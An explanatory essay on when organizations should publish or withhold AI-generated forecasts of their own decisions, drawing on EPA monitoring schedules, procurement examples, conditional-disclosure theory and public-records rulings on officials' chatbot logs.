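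G is usually the hardest figure to estimate, especially the part that comes from accountability, because nobody knows how many errors outsiders would have found. If the stake is at most $80,000 and release adds at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, publishing costs at most $16,000. The city then only has to judge whether publication is worth more than that, which is much easier than putting an exact value on it.

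### Three cases

The figures in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Forecast | Gain from release | Stake | Accuracy added | Cost of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's inspection target | $2,000 | $100,000 | 85 points | $85,000 |
| Cost of a $10 million bridge, five bidders | $200,000 | $70,000 | 30 points | $21,000 |
| Cost of the same bridge, one bidder | $20,000 | $700,000 | 30 points | $210,000 |
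| Next quarter's interest rate | $10 million | none | 5 points | none |

Suppose an AI system recommends which of 20 factories to inspect tomorrow, and inspectors follow it 90% of the time. Without the forecast, someone guessing the target would be right 5% of the time. A manager who expects the visit can hide a violation that would do $100,000 of harm if inspectors missed it. The only benefit of publishing the forecast is that managers would have their paperwork ready, so it should stay private.

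American air monitoring provides some evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish the days on which some of its monitors would run, often one day in three. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared the monitors' schedules with estimates of pollution based partly on satellite data. Between 2014 and 2020, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher near the one-in-three sites on days their monitors were off, and about 4% higher near daily sites on days their monitors happened to be off. Daily sites have no published days off, so the published schedule may not explain all of the 9%.

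*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) found a similar pattern at sites where monitors ran one day in six. Pollution was only 1.6% higher on unmonitored days on average, but the gap rose above 7% when a county was close to breaking the legal limit and nearly disappeared when its air was clean. After an agency permanently shut a monitor down, pollution no longer rose on what would have been its days off, which is strong evidence that people were responding to the schedule. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments, as well as factories, may have been responding to it.

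The EPA said its own analyses did not support the inspector general's findings, but it did not share those analyses. It stopped posting the calendar in December 2024 anyway.

For the bridge, both the stake and the gain from publishing an estimate depend on competition. A lone bidder who knows the most the state would pay can charge that much, while a bidder with four rivals would probably lose the contract by doing so. The $200,000 gain is based on bids falling by 2%, which is cautious compared with the 9-point drop in winning bids on Oklahoma's bridges. The state should publish the estimate if it expects five independent bidders and withhold it if it expects a single bidder or a cartel.

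The central bank wants lenders to predict its interest rate decisions correctly. The $10 million gain from publishing is based on assuming that each wrong guess costs the economy $200 million and that the forecast raises lenders' accuracy from 80% to 85%. The formula therefore favors publishing, but it omits the risk that officials will stick to the forecast after the economy changes because people have taken it as a promise. If that mistake would cost $400 million, a 2.5% chance of it would cancel the gain. Nobody has measured that chance, so a bank could reasonably decide either way. The case for privacy is much clearer for a forecast of when the bank would stop defending its currency, because traders are then its adversaries and the stake is enormous.

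### Between full release and full secrecy

Organizations have several options besides publishing a forecast immediately and never publishing it.

| Option | What it protects | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Release after a delay | The current decision | Habits that may help predict the next one |
| A range or category | The exact figure | Which side of a line the organization is on |
| The decision rule without the current output | Internal facts | The output, to anyone who has the inputs |
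| Access for auditors only | The bargaining position | Nothing to outsiders, so it brings no gain in competition or planning |
| Random choice | The choice, until the draw | The odds |
| Disclosure only if the other side also discloses | Everything, if the other side refuses | What the two sides agreed to exchange |

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada both release their staff's forecasts after about five years. Researchers can then check how accurate the forecasts were and what they imply about the bank's decisions. Witmer and Jain describe work that used the old Canadian forecasts to estimate how policy responded to inflation and to the strength of the economy under different governors. Inflation and economic strength move together so closely that the estimates for some governors put almost all the weight on one of them. Old forecasts therefore reveal some of a bank's decision rule,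 but not very precisely. A city that negotiates with the same vendor every three years should be more careful, since its last forecast may be a good guide to its next limit price. It could publish the accuracy of its forecasts right away and release the individual figures later.

Publishing a range or cutoff can serve the organization better than full disclosure or secrecy, as in the stress test theory. Publishing a few worked examples is risky because people may copy them. Since 2019 the Fed had illustrated its stress test models by applying them to hypothetical loan portfolios. In a 2020 summary of their work, Leitner and Williams suggest that too many banks might copy those portfolios, because banks know how the Fed will judge them. Similarly, a city that published three highly rated proposals would probably receive many more like them.

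The Bank of Canada publishes the formula that its staff's models use to set the interest rate, but not the rate path it currently produces. Witmer and Jain caution that the formula may not describe how the Governing Council decides. An organization can also explain its rule to one person at a time. In *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) use the example of a car insurer that tells each driver what to change and what the new premium would be, without revealing its pricing model. They show that tailored explanations let the insurer predict accident costs at least as accurately as a single explanation for everybody would.

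Such advice can mislead people if it exaggerates the benefit of a change. Suppose an insurer's simplified explanation implies that a $200 driving course will cut a driver's premium by $300, when the true cut is $100. A driver who takes the course ends up $100 worse off. Vo and colleagues prove that an explanation can be safe for every driver, whatever a change costs them, only if it never overstates how much a helpful change would lower the prediction. A city could similarly tell a rejected vendor that hiring two certified security specialists would raise its rating from 55 to 70. Vendors that compared their advice could still reconstruct parts of the model.

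Restricted access works only if the people with access have nothing to gain from the forecast. The EPA now limits access to its monitoring calendar to state, local and tribal agencies and their laboratories. But a state whose air fails the federal standard may have to impose expensive pollution controls, and a 2017 study put the possible cost to San Antonio at up to $36.2 billion. The inspector general therefore warned that agencies might schedule monitor maintenance for days when they expect dirty air, but found none that had done so.

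Taking a calendar offline also does little if the schedule is regular, because a factory that sees a technician visit a monitor can count the days to the next visit. If visits were random, the factory would know only that any given day had a one-in-three chance of a visit. The EPA used a fixed schedule because technicians have to collect each sample in person, and random visits would cost states more. Random selection works well for inspections, where many targets are about equally good and a regulator can give riskier factories a higher chance of being picked. It works poorly for purchasing, because a city that picked vendors at random would lose the benefit of choosing among them.

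### Disclosure that depends on the other side

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute some territory. One has a strong army, which it could prove by admitting inspectors, and the proof might prevent a war. But the inspectors would also learn where the country is vulnerable to a surprise attack, so it may refuse to admit them, and the two countries may then fight a war that both would rather have avoided.

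DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine that each side hands its decisions to a program. The program reveals its owner's secret only if the other side's program does the same and carries out an agreed deal. Otherwise it reveals nothing and acts to hold down the other side's payoff. They prove that the two sides can then reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least the payoff it would expect under this punishment, including deals that waste none of the possible gains.

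The programs could wait for each other forever, since each one's choice depends on the other's. They can avoid this by usually simulating each other but, with a small probability, cooperating without checking, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. To keep secrets from leaking during the check, copies of two AI agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer. The computer would release only the information that both sides had agreed to share, and would erase everything if a copy tried to send out more.

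A city could use such a system to show a vendor when support for its old software ends, but only after the vendor's program had revealed the vendor's costs and committed to a pricing formula. No city can do this yet. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor AI systems have the necessary transparency and ability to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that requiring parties to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

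A neutral broker is a cruder substitute that already works. Each side privately tells the broker its limit price, and if a deal is possible, the broker sets the price halfway between the two. If the city would pay up to $540,000 and the vendor would accept $480,000, the price is $510,000. But if the city reported a limit of only $500,000, it would pay $490,000, so both sides have a reason to misreport, and if they misreport by too much, the deal fails. The programs in the theory avoid this problem because they can verify each other's secrets.

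### Why timing matters

Like the bargaining positions in the *Merrill* ruling, a forecast of a single decision loses most of its value to an adversary once the organization has decided. A model stays useful to an adversary for as long as the organization uses it, and nobody can recall a published copy. This was one of Barr's objections to opening the Fed's stress test. An organization that isn't sure whether publication is harmful should therefore start with a kind of publication it can stop.

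Suppose publication is equally likely to be harmless and gain a city $50,000 a year, or to be harmful and lose it $100,000 a year. If the city publishes its model permanently, it can expect to lose $125,000 over five years. If it publishes only forecasts for one year, and continues only if they prove harmless, it can expect to lose $25,000 in the first year and gain $100,000 over the next four, for an average gain of $75,000.

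Access to data is easier to withdraw than a model. Texas gave a company air monitor readings every five minutes, and a national news organization reported allegations that the company had used them to time its emissions so that a nearby monitor recorded less pollution. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants the same kind of access but revoked it after an allegation that a regulated company was changing its operations to avoid high readings.

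### What to do before and after release

An organization should decide whether to publish a forecast before it runs the system, so that staff can't rerun it until they like the answer. If one run in five gives a figure low enough to suit the city, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one such figure. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and publish only some of the results. This sender does worse than one who can't run extra tests if readers are unsure enough about how many the sender can run and the sender could gain from choosing among them. The city can avoid this problem by fixing the number of runs in advance and letting an auditor check the log.

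The city can also prove later that it did not alter a forecast it kept private. When it makes the forecast, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. No one can learn anything useful from the code as long as the file also contains some random text. When the city releases the file, anyone can check it against the code.

The log should include the prompt, the model version, the time, everyone who opened the forecast and what the organization eventually decided. The list of readers helps to trace a leak, and the decisions show whether the forecasts were accurate. In Britain, the ICO tells public bodies to move official information that staff generate with AI into a records system and keep it for a set period. A body can't refuse to release such information merely because it is wrong, but it can explain its doubts to the person who asked.

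When an organization does publish, it should give everyone the forecast at the same time and in a form they can use. Texas counted its five-minute readings as public information, but getting them required a server to receive them. That favored companies with technical staff over people living near the plant.

After release, the organization has to check how people respond, using evidence those people can't influence. The EPA's monitors could not detect pollution on days they weren't running, so the inspector general turned to satellite data. A city should likewise compare its vendors' prices with those that other cities pay, not with estimates from a system trained on the same vendors' past bids. It could also publish forecasts for a random half of its contracts and compare prices. But if prices typically vary by 10% for other reasons and publication raises them by 2%, the city would need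 about 400 contracts in each half to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Most cities would have to pool their results with others.

### Rules for AI advice in government and business

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly covers which AI records to keep and who can demand them. It includes little about when publishing a forecast would help the other side.

The U.S. National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how federal agencies should decide which prompts and outputs are federal records. According to FedScoop, using AI does not in itself create a record, and agencies need not keep what staff produce for "personal convenience". An audit trail of employees' activity in an AI system isn't a record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency uses it in an investigation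 (quoted in Government Executive, 2026). So an agency that wants to know who read a forecast will probably need its own rule for keeping the audit trail.

The media lawyer Steve Zansberg wrote in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that no American court had published a decision on whether the public can demand officials' chatbot conversations. The Texas Department of Transportation released many of its employees' exchanges with ChatGPT, but the federal housing department refused to release the prompts and responses it had used in drafting policy, saying they were part of its deliberations. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chats.

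Reporters asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies for ChatGPT logs. The governor's office argued that the chats were working papers and "internal, predecisional deliberations", according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026). A forecast of the state's own decision would fit that description well. The state's Office of Open Records largely sided with the governor's office in February 2026, but a lawyer for the state's news media association says each chat is still public unless the agency proves that an exemption applies.

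Private companies don't have to answer public records requests, but they can still be unable to keep a forecast private in court. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant named Heppner could not keep exchanges with Anthropic's Claude from prosecutors. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* recounts that Heppner had used the public version of Claude without direction from a lawyer, and that agents found the exchanges on Heppner's devices. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, in the Stanford Law Review, reports that the judge considered the fact that Claude is not an attorney enough for the ruling, and that legal commentators disagree about this.

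The law firm Williams Mullen advised companies in June 2026 to avoid public AI tools for sensitive legal matters, because the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain relevant prompts and outputs. If a company asks a chatbot for the most it should pay a supplier, and the supplier later sues over the contract, the supplier's lawyers could learn that price just before the next contract comes up.

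### The case for publishing by default

Openness in Bellingham, Washington, uncovered messages that a losing bidder could not have known to ask about. Reporters used a public records request to get city employees' ChatGPT messages. In some of them, KNKX (2026) reported, an employee asked for contract requirements that would "favor" one software company and "exclude" another "without explicitly saying so". The favored company won a large city contract with a bid $1 million higher than its rival's, according to My Bellingham Now. The city then launched an independent investigation. A higher bid can still be the better one, and the messages alone don't prove that the requirements decided the award.

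Zansberg argues that the public is entitled to know what shaped an AI system's output, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to make a policy. The publication test gives another reason to publish by default, because only the office knows the stake and how accurate its system is. Under that default, the office has to produce its figures whenever it wants an exception, whereas nobody may ever ask for them if secrecy is the default.

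An organization can also withhold only the sensitive parts of a record. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reported that Washington cities released their chat logs after blacking out the parts that contained sensitive computer code or details of an active police investigation.

### The case for privacy by default

The argument for privacy is that wrongly publishing a forecast is harder to undo than wrongly withholding one. An office can release a withheld forecast the next month and still get much of the benefit of publication. If it wrongly publishes one before a negotiation, it can't take the forecast back, and taxpayers pay a higher price. Most organizations also sign too few contracts to find out whether publication is hurting them.

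Keeping forecasts private may also make them better, because people can include awkward facts in their prompts, such as a failed trial of the rival's product. Anyone who thinks publication is safe can first test that on old forecasts, at little risk.

The two arguments mostly apply at different times, so they conflict less than they seem to. The risk of giving the other side leverage is greatest before the decision, but publishing the forecasts afterward keeps much of the benefit of accountability. Releasing the Bellingham messages after the city had signed would still have exposed them, though perhaps too late to save the $1 million. An auditor who could read the log from the start might have caught the problem in time without showing any bidder the city's plans.

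A sensible default is therefore to keep a forecast private until the organization can no longer change the decision, give an independent auditor access throughout, and publish the forecast afterward unless the organization can show a specific harm. Earlier release makes sense when several bidders are competing and the forecast is mainly about the job itself, such as what a bridge will cost to build. A longer delay makes sense when the same counterparty will soon bargain over the same thing again.
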